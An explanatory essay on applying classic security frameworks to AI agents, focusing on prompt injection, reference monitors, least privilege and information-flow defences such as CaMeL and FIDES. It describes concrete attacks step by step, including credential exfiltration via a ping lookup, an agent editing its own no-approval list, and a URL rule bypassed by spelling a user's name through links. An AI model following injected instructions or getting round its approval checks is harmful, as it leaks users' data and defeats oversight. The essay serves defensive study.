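# Whether established security frameworks can be adapted to autonomous AI agents, and where they fail

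## What security frameworks assume, and the case that AI agents break it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model works on a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. A person may approve some of the steps or none. A tool is any program the model can run, such as a web browser, a mailbox search or a command line. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The user states the goal in ordinary language, and the model chooses the steps.

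An AI agent runs in a short loop, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces in detail. A program around the model, called the runtime, combines the user's request, the agent's stored notes and a description of each available tool into one list of messages and passes it to the model. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, the runtime executes the call, adds the result to the list and passes the longer list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit. So nobody writes down the sequence of actions in advance, and the emails the agent reads end up in the same list as the user's request.

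Agents differ considerably in how much they do alone. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy and rates the security risk as higher at each level. The lowest level is a model that gives one response to one request. Systems that call tools by preset logic fall in between, and the highest level is systems that plan, act and learn continuously.

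A framework, in the sense that matters here, is a published body of principles, requirements or measures by which an organisation secures a system or shows that it is safe. There are four main kinds:

- Design principles guide the engineer who builds a system. The classic set dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, put forward eight. One of them is least privilege: a program or person gets only the permissions that the task needs. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still putting the same list in front of a computer security class four decades later.
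- Access rules settle who may do what to which resource. Under role-based access, for instance, a payroll clerk can open salary records because of her job, and a warehouse clerk cannot.
- Catalogues of safeguards give an organisation a list of protective measures to work through. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups such work under six functions, which Lazer and colleagues give as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.
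- Safety standards set out what a maker has to show about a product. The EU's AI Act does this by law for high-risk AI systems. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, list technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after release among its duties.

### The monitor at the boundary

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported what a panel of specialists thought this would take. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access who writes a program to take control of the machine. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

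Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that no request be able to bypass it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. Commercial systems of the day fell well short. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program was working on a user's behalf. The system and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

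*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, adapts this framework to AI agents. An untrusted system sends requests across a boundary to the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. The policy states which actions and flows of information are permissible. The reference monitor, which is part of the trusted computing base, checks each request against the policy and allows or refuses it. In the email agent example, it allows a request to search the mailbox but refuses a request to post the mailbox to an unknown web address, whether the model sent it because of a mistake, a trick or some aim of its own.

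Anderson's scheme also depends on positively identifying every user at all times, because the monitor cannot look up permissions for an unidentified user. Saltzer and Schroeder called the named entity a principal, which they defined as the entity to which a system grants authorisations and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". The same name therefore determines what a program may do and identifies whom investigators should question afterwards.

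### The argument in four steps

Critics of the old frameworks come from several fields and seldom lay their reasoning out step by step. In order, it goes like this:

1. Frameworks assume fixed control. Somebody knows the program, writes the policy before the program runs, and can point to the boundary where the policy applies.
2. Frameworks assume fixed accountability. For every outcome there is a party one can name who caused it, could have foreseen it and could have stopped it.
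3. AI agents violate both assumptions.
4. So the concepts behind the frameworks need replacing, and extending them is not enough.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) states the assumption of fixed control most bluntly, saying that existing architectures rely on "deterministic entities, static permissions, and predictable interactions". Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, divide the assumption into four parts. Conventional security engineers expect to define acceptable behaviour before release, and they expect tests and reviews at that stage to provide some evidence of how the system will behave afterwards. They also treat a compromised system as an exception and expect authority to pass unchanged between clearly identified parties.

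A phone app fits these assumptions fairly well. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an Android app has a developer and a fixed purpose. The developer picks the permissions from a list, the user sees them at installation, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them.

The claim about fixed control is only partly right. The 1972 panel designed its monitor for a hostile user running arbitrary programs, so the monitor could not depend on knowing what those programs would do. It did need the monitor itself to be sound, the rules to be settled and identities to be reliable. People need to know how a program will behave when they decide what the rules should be or certify a product before anyone uses it. Unpredictable programs are a much newer problem for writing policy than for enforcing it.

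*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) states the claim about accountability most clearly. It calls this the Localisability Assumption, which holds that for any consequential outcome, at least one identifiable agent has enough causal involvement and enough knowledge to bear meaningful responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga find this assumption in every accountability framework "from Roman tort law to the EU AI Act". Jenkins and colleagues add the remaining element, the ability to stop the outcome. They require a human overseer to have the causal power to intervene as well as the knowledge and authority to do so.

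"Every framework" is too strong, because some laws make a party pay for harm whether or not anyone foresaw it. Jenkins and colleagues themselves cite the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which makes clear that software can count as a product for no-fault liability. Still, security frameworks do seem to make this assumption normally. An audit log, for example, is of little use to an investigator unless it names someone who made a decision.

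### How agents violate the assumptions

Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes many small programs as it runs. There may also be no developer with a purpose in mind, only a user's one-sentence request.

The policy then has to change too. The email agent at first needs permission to search mail and write one file. If the user reads the summary and adds, "now send it to the team", the agent also needs permission to send mail, and by then it has already read messages from strangers. Whoever or whatever grants that permission has to do so at that moment, based on a short and probably vague request.

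Agents also make it harder to enforce permissions at a clear boundary. Android checks permissions at a point where a request has a clear meaning, such as reading the contact list. An agent that operates a web browser may produce only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks has almost no bearing on what the user cares about. Christodorescu and colleagues identify another problem when builders rely on the model itself to enforce the rules. A monitor that correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests still lets 1 per cent through, so an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

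Chen and colleagues combine these points in a scenario. A developer asks an agent to summarise recent issues on a software project and update the documentation. One issue contains hidden text telling the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction to follow. The agent has all the developer's permissions, so each step runs as an ordinary local action and appears in the logs as a legitimate-looking tool call. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) draws the strongest conclusion from such cases, which is that the boundary conventional software keeps between untrusted data and executable instructions "collapses entirely" in agents.

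Existing access-rule software accepts only one subject per request, but a request from an agent may involve several. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a typical chain in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which calls a tool, which calls another agent. The software reduces this chain to a single member, usually the most recent caller, and so loses the information about who passed what authority to whom. A similar problem arises across organisations. Jenkins and colleagues note that one agent may combine a base model, plug-ins, a retrieval system and sub-agents from different contributors. They add that a human supervisor may see only the final output, when the event that mattered took place several tool calls earlier and is recorded in a log held by another company.

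How far this holds depends on the agent. A system that calls two tools by preset logic is close to a fixed program. Pirch and colleagues distinguish managed coding assistants from more open agents because the assistants' vendors control the environment, tools and permissions more tightly. For agents that take open-ended tasks and install new abilities as they go, the claim that they break the usual assumptions looks solid, and hardly anyone on either side disputes it.

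### Two answers

The most direct call to replace established security frameworks comes from a horizon-scanning study, in which specialists try to spot coming problems before there is much data on them. Jenkins and colleagues report on a meeting of thirty experts from academia, industry and government, held at the Universitat Politècnica de València from 11 to 13 March 2026. The experts came from Canada, China, the EU, the UK and the US. The lead researcher opened with an overview of recent developments in agentic AI, including an example based on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that works inside a user's own files and accounts. The organisers then split the experts into three fixed groups, each with two facilitators.

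Each day, people wrote down ideas alone, discussed and clustered them in subgroups of four or five, and then merged their clusters with those from the rest of their group. The first day covered future uses of agents and the security and privacy problems these might bring, the second what makes the problems hard, and the third research and policy. After each session, the facilitators combined the three groups' results and used them to plan the next day. The team also ran a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on its own machines to help summarise the moderators' notes and group similar themes.

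The verdict is firm. Consent, contextual integrity, traceability, certification and vulnerability all grew up around "bounded, deterministic, attributable systems", agents violate those foundations, and the field therefore needs "reconceptualisation rather than refinement". (Contextual integrity is the theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people first shared it.)

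This is expert judgement, gathered with some care, rather than measurement. Nobody in Valencia tested an agent against an old framework and a new one, and the article gives no count of how many of the thirty would endorse the verdict. The example in the opening talk may also have biased the discussion a little, since Pirch and colleagues think OpenClaw-type agents have the broadest and least centrally governed exposure to attack of any publicly available agents.

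The body of the article is also milder than its conclusion. Some experts wanted to discard the theory of contextual integrity, while others thought its underlying intuition was sound and only its application needed to change. Jenkins and colleagues seem to be describing refinement when they write that the task for legal accountability is to make scattered existing duties work across a whole chain of suppliers, and not simply to invent accountability from scratch.

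The opposite answer comes from systems security, the branch of computer security concerned with building reliable systems out of unreliable parts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes nearly everything about how agents behave, and includes a section on why they do not map naturally onto the picture of boundary and monitor. It proposes putting the AI model on the untrusted side of the boundary, as an operating system does with any process, and enforcing the policy outside the model. The model's unpredictability is then no more of a problem than the malicious user's was in 1972. The security argument should hold for any model, including one that an attacker has already fooled.

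The same paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and traces each to a breach of an established security principle. This evidence is suggestive, but the principles are so broad that it is fairly easy to find a broken one after an attack. The paper claims the principles would prevent attacks only if they can be put into practice, and it lists open research problems that stand in the way.

Pirch and colleagues matched the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system. They treated the model as an untrusted user, the runtime as the kernel (the core that controls what programs can access), and the tools as system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel. They then examined four widely used agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in one shared context, whereas an operating system would keep processes separate. All four also enforced file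 access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so an attacker who subverted the text processing was well placed to subvert the rules too.

OpenClaw collected more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in roughly its first half-year. That record is poor evidence that old security ideas cannot cope with agents, because the builders of these agents had left out some of the most basic of those ideas. Pirch and colleagues hold that established techniques can mitigate many of the vulnerabilities, but that some abilities of agents remain insecure by design.

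### Principle or mechanism

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both accept that agents break the usual assumptions, and they share a remedy. One direction that Jenkins and colleagues find promising is to lock certain actions behind hard-coded rules and leave the rest of the agent's reasoning flexible, and a hard-coded rule that the agent cannot bypass is a small reference monitor. The camps also talk largely about different concepts, so each could be right about its own. The Valencia list runs from consent to vulnerability, while the systems-security list consists of least privilege, a tamper-resistant trusted computing base, a check on every request, secure information flow, and design that allows for human error.

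They disagree about step 4, which does not follow from the first three steps. Even if agents violate an assumption behind a framework, the concept needs replacing only if the concept itself depends on that assumption. If only the usual implementation depends on it, engineers can keep the concept but need a new way to implement it.

Tallam, for example, accepts the criticism but not the conclusion. He gives five reasons why existing access-rule software does not extend to agents: it evaluates single requests rather than plans, recognises only simple principals, cannot express that a delegate holds only part of its delegator's authority, keeps no record of a session, and can return only yes or no. Yet he describes his own design as applying "unchanged principles to this changed setting".

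The question for each concept is therefore whether the principle fails or only the mechanism that implements it. Only the mechanism has failed if a different one could implement the principle for an agent. For example, software that identifies only the most recent caller can be replaced with software that carries the whole chain of delegation. The principle has failed if harm still occurs when a system follows it fully, or if no mechanism could implement it without removing what makes the agent useful.

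That last condition matters because "grant only what the task needs" can remain true and still protect no one, if nobody can work out what an open-ended task needs. Some cases are also hard to classify. Tallam describes sequences of actions in which each step is permitted but the combination leaks confidential data. A monitor can check every request, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and still miss the leak. This could be a failure of the principle, or it could mean that the monitor needs to keep track of earlier requests. The second reading seems better, provided that somebody can write a rule for which sequences to block.

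The same question applies to accountability, about which the critics make their most ambitious claim. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that beyond a certain degree of autonomy, no additional oversight, transparency or auditing can make it possible to identify a single responsible party. If they are right, better record-keeping will not solve the problem, though it would remain open whether responsibility could be shared among several parties instead.

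## Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

Many of the best-known attacks on computers pass off data as a command. In a buffer overflow, the attacker sends a program more input than it has room for, and the surplus spills into neighbouring memory. If the surplus is machine code and the attacker can make the processor jump to it, the processor runs it. Processor makers responded with the no-execute bit, which marks regions of memory as non-executable. An operating system can use it to make every region either writable or executable but never both, a rule called W⊕X. Incoming data has to go into writable memory, so the processor will not run it, no matter what it contains.

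Attackers found a way around this rule. They string together fragments of code already in executable memory, using the program's own instructions to do damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still calls the rule foundational, and the rule does greatly limit what attackers can use.

Databases have a similar defence, called the parameterised query. It prevents SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a field such as a website's name box. If the website pastes that text straight into a command, the fragment can turn a search for one customer into a command to list them all. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the gap. The database then treats the text only as a name to look up.

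A language model has no place for such a marking. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which it uses to predict the next token. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he chose the name "prompt injection" because developers were repeating the mistake behind SQL injection, joining trusted and untrusted text.

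Developers insert markers to show where the user's words end and a tool's output begins, and train models to give the user's words priority. But the markers are only more tokens, and the priority is a learned behavior. Willison (2026) describes experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models seemed to give more weight to the style of a passage than to the markers around it. When a user wrote a message that imitated a model's private reasoning and included a claim that policy allowed the request, models such as gpt-oss-20b complied despite their training.

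### The confused deputy

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned web developers against taking the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection too far. He argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that parameterised queries work because a database treats commands and data differently. A model makes no such distinction, so prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. He prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

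Norm Hardy described the original case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let its customers run a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data. Hardy's remedy was for customers to supply their own permission to write to the file along with its name, so that the compiler would not need to use its own authority on their behalf.

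David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that no such repair exists for it. He wants designers to assume that anyone who can give the model text can use every tool it can call, and to limit the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a model. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

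This argument seems right about whether a model can be guaranteed to keep instructions and data separate, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a model will confuse them. A human assistant also reads both the boss's notes and the junk mail, and mostly keeps them apart. Whether that level of reliability is enough for a model depends on who is sending the untrusted data.

### When the trusted part is only usually right

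If an agent's builders rely on the model to reject injected instructions, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues invite readers to imagine a memory defence built on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. The arithmetic is discouraging. If a monitor errs with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

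1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a monitor errs 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of getting past it at least once. The chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts. If the error rate is cut to 0.1 per cent, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63 per cent chance, which a script can make.

The formula exaggerates what repetition alone achieves, because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for a model from late 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38 and 99 per cent. Presumably attacks failed in some scenarios however often they were tried. The formula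 does, however, leave out attackers who learn from each failure.

A defence can rely on probability and still be secure, as cryptography does. Someone guessing a 128-bit key at random succeeds with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸ per guess, and cryptographers have mathematical reasons to think that no other method does much better. A model's 1 per cent failure rate, by contrast, is an average over the attacks that somebody tested, and an attacker can look for others. Christodorescu and colleagues add that this search can be efficient, because models work on continuous quantities that an attacker can adjust gradually towards a failure. They suspect that it may be impossible to build provable defences on top of such models.

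Defences that rely on a model's own judgement have tended to do well against a fixed list of attacks but fail against attackers who adapt to them. These defences include training the model to ignore injected text, marking off the data, and having a second model screen the input. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

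Attack success rates are falling. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios when two extra layers of protection were on, and succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time without them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts on its newer models got past the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code. By the end of August, the researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past it that he said worked 80 per cent of the time. He got the agent to unpack an archive and then run code that silently loaded a malicious file from it. The malware ran even though the model never followed an instruction from the attacker, which is why Willison accepts a reader's objection that this is not strictly prompt injection.

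### Eleven attacks and five principles

If the model can't enforce security itself, something outside it must. The main evidence that established security principles would work comes from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which traced eleven attacks to violations of those principles. All eleven violated secure information flow. Six also violated least privilege, three bypassed a check that should have covered every request, two tampered with the trusted computing base, and two exploited predictable human error.

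Ordinary fixes would have stopped several of these attacks. Claude Code asked for human approval before running most commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable and starts by looking up that computer's name on the internet. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them into the name, so the lookup sent them out. Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands that needed no approval. A reviewer using Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list of security design principles might well have caught both flaws before release.

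Other cases are much harder to defend against. A page on the code-sharing site GitHub steered ChatGPT Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, to a site where the user was logged in. The agent copied the user's personal details and pasted them into the attacker's page. Every step was a click or paste of the kind the agent routinely makes. The paper advises against asking users to confirm each page visit, since they lack the patience and expertise. It describes sandboxing or information flow control for models as a better answer, but one that is still an open problem. Microsoft's Copilot leaked emails through a link, which is hard to prevent because nobody can list all the safe web addresses. The paper's appendix covers nine of the eleven cases and acknowledges that the proposed defence for each is difficult, costly or unsolved.

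So the claim that the principles would have prevented the attacks is too strong. In perhaps half the cases, nobody yet knows how to apply them to an agent without severely limiting what it can do. The sample is also narrow, with ten of the eleven attacks taken from Rehberger's blog, and there is no comparison group of agents that followed the principles and suffered attacks anyway. The paper's summary table and text differ on which principles were relevant to three of the attacks, so matching attacks to principles involves a good deal of judgement.

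A better test is to build an agent that enforces secure information flow, the principle common to all eleven cases, and then attack it. Two groups did this in 2025.

### Taking the decision away from the model

Both groups started from a two-model design that Willison published in 2023. A privileged model talks to the user and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a label, such as "email summary 1", without seeing its contents.

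CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, repairs a gap in this scheme. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Willison walks through what happens:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a cut-down version of the Python language: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
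2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program line by line.
3. At the second line, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin. The address came out of an email that a stranger may have written, so it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the address is not one the user already trusts, the system can ask the user to approve it.

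With two models alone, an attacker could still plant a false address for Bob and receive whatever the agent sent. The last two steps, the tags and the policies, prevent this. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes tags that also record who may read each value, and policies that are small functions returning "allow" or "deny" for a particular tool call. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction can at worst change the value of one variable, because the only model that reads it has no tools.

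Microsoft's system, FIDES, keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. One label says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine as well. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both:

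{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dan} = {Ben, Cara}

If any input is untrusted, the result is also treated as untrusted. Fixed software then applies two rules before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the call, and it may send information only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. A designer can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for example by letting untrusted data influence the body of a message but not the decision to send it or the choice of recipient.

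With these rules alone, everything an agent did after opening its first email would count as untrusted, which would make it nearly useless. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and gives the planning model only the variables' names. To summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planning model fetches the emails into one variable, has a quarantined model summarise them into a second, and sends the second without access to its contents.

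Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the emails, such as whether one of them asks for a meeting. FIDES can then limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker might still flip the answer, but one bit is too small to carry an instruction, so the policy can allow it.

This guarantee is narrower than it might seem. An email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the agent would deliver it. FIDES blocks only direct flows of data, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may be able to infer a little about what it has read. Costa and colleagues chose not to close that leak because that would effectively ban the agent from writing anything publicly visible after it read anything confidential.

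### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, a standard test for such systems, has 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) settings, with an attacker's instructions planted in the data. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent. With policies switched off, 21 succeeded against FIDES. With policies on, none did. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three, which the team ruled out after inspecting them by hand.)

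The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking, according to Costa and colleagues.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, policy enforced | FIDES, policy enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

In three of the four settings, FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to enforcement, but far from all of it. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o, now an old model, confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent.

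The 2026 figures for CaMeL show the same pattern more sharply. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design that keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59, though CaMeL had the lowest attack rate in the comparison. A competitor adapted the software for this rerun, so the result may somewhat understate CaMeL's performance. But *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which tested CaMeL on newly written cases in November, found a similar completion rate of 27.5 per cent. Attacks succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time with no defence and 2.5 per cent against CaMeL. All the reported percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that there were about forty cases and that only one attack succeeded against CaMeL.

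In the same test, another defence called PromptArmor let through 7.5 per cent of attacks and kept task completion at 90 per cent. That looks like the better trade-off for an agent that books meeting rooms. But testing on a fixed set of cases overstates the strength of any defence that an attacker can study and work around. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks automatically, tested a filter called PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model. The filter cut the success rate of the standard attack to zero, but it also lowered task completion from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. With the filter still in place, the generated attacks succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time.

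Researchers are now trying to extend CaMeL and make it more practical. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents, where an injection planted in one agent's database could otherwise spread to the next agent. It describes CaMeL's loss of capability as comparatively modest, which is hard to reconcile with losing 29 tasks out of 97, and predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 somewhat supports this prediction.

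### Agents that click and type

This protection is hardest to apply to the agents that need it most. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1 per cent with them.

CaMeL's policies only work for tools with a clear meaning, and a click has none. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design by having the privileged model write the whole plan before the system observes the screen, with a branch for every situation the model can foresee. For example, the plan might close a cookie notice if one is visible and take a different action if the login page appears. These plans had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and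 4 in an average AgentDojo plan, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data works better than one might expect. Foerster and colleagues took the 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. The protected version solved 28 per cent of them on a single try, and 57 per cent when a task counted as solved if any of five plans succeeded.

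Because the plan is already fixed, the screen cannot introduce new instructions. But an attacker can still use what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker puts a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model reports it as a cookie notice. The plan's instruction to close the notice then sends the agent to the attacker's website. This closely resembles the attack that got around W⊕X, in which the attacker adds no code and exploits code that is already there. The researchers tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both.

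For agents that work only in a browser, it may be better to monitor the messages that the browser sends to websites instead of the agent's clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues point to a system called ceLLMate that does this. A request to delete a file has to leave the browser as a recognisable message, whatever the agent clicked. Foerster and colleagues note that desktop programs have no such common layer.

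### Instructions the agent needs

Agents often have to follow instructions in untrusted text to complete a task. Costa and colleagues found that many of the banking tasks FIDES failed involved reading a file and doing what it said, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocked these actions, as its designers intended. In 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks, the right sequence of steps depended on what the agent found while doing the task.

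Christodorescu and colleagues give a milder example. A user asks an agent to summarise an issue on a software project, and the agent sees that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary, and the text that prompted it came from outside, but most users would be pleased to have it. Tool documentation is a stronger example of useful outside text, since an agent that ignored it could not use the tool.

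The closest precedent is dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and runs new code. Web pages do this all the time, and browsers make it tolerably safe by tracking the address each script came from, letting the page's owner list permitted sources, and allowing a script from elsewhere to run in a compartment with few powers. Agents lack equivalent protections. It is hard to establish where an instruction in the model's context came from, the model has no reliable internal compartment for partly trusted instructions, and no owner has decided in advance which outside sources the task should draw on.

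If the task is to follow what a document says, separating instructions from documents defeats the task, so the problem lies in the principle as well as the mechanism. A designer can still narrow the job. Willison quotes a 2025 paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose design patterns make agents safer by stopping them from "solving arbitrary tasks". *AutoDojo* found that attacks on banking tasks succeeded more often when the agent had more freedom. With no defence in place, its attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the user had specified everything, 23.2 per cent when the request left some gaps, and 66.7 per cent when it left the choice of action open.

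Older systems allow authorised exceptions. Under information flow control, a person or policy can endorse a particular piece of untrusted data, such as signed documentation from a known supplier, for a particular purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this but warns that a signature proves where a text came from, not that it is safe to follow.

### Rules that are enforced but wrong

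A monitor can also work perfectly and enforce the wrong rule. A fixed rule let Anthropic's chat assistant fetch only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared in pages it had already fetched. The rule was meant to stop an attacker from getting the assistant to write private facts into a web address and visit it. In July 2026, as Willison recounts, Ayush Paul showed how to get around it. His website had a page of links, one for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another such page, with instructions for the assistant to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name. The assistant followed one permitted link after another, and the site's log recorded the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the assistant follow links in fetched pages.

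The rule failed because the people who wrote it had not thought of spelling, not because a model failed to enforce it. Similarly, in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents reached the open internet through a package service they had permission to use.

Testing FIDES produced a subtler case, in which a user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates of recent payments counted as trusted, but the description of one payment was untrusted and was therefore stored in a variable. The planner never opened the variable. It guessed that the transaction was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted data had influenced the decision, and AgentDojo marked the task as a success.

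CaMeL requires users to write and maintain security policies, a limitation its paper acknowledges. Willison says this makes him nervous, and that after two decades of working on application security he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud.

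## Least privilege when the task is not fixed

The standard advice for writing the policies that a monitor enforces is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every program and user to have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reasons were that an accident or error would do less damage, and that investigators would have fewer programs to examine if someone misused a privilege.

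Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job is. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example of an airline, a booking clerk can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding clerk can print the passenger list for his own flights. These jobs change so little that the airline can write down their permissions once. Role-based access sets staff permissions the same way, and a phone app's permissions screen does much the same for software.

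Role-based access is a compromise, because a role covers everything an employee might need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that organisations accepted this compromise because they could not set permissions for each task a person did. Many now give agents permissions the same way, so an agent that is only booking a meeting room may also hold the password to the customer database. Noyan thinks agents could make least privilege easier to apply, since their tasks arrive as text that software can read.

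In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's needs. The paper recommends short-lived permissions for each task, so that an agent does not inherit all of its user's permissions. The hard part is working out which permissions a task needs.

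### One issue, two tasks

In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers share code and track problems, to say that the team is done. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The researchers list the permissions for the first task, and those for the second task, in the second column, follow from the same reasoning.

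| Permission | Comment on the issue | Summarise the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Yes | Yes |
| Write in its comment box | Yes | No |
| Use anything else in GitLab or the browser session | No | No |

No developer could have written either column in advance, because neither task exists until the user types it. Both columns are still easy to work out. As with the email agent, the difficulty is in switching from one to the other, because by then the agent has read a page that may contain text written by strangers.

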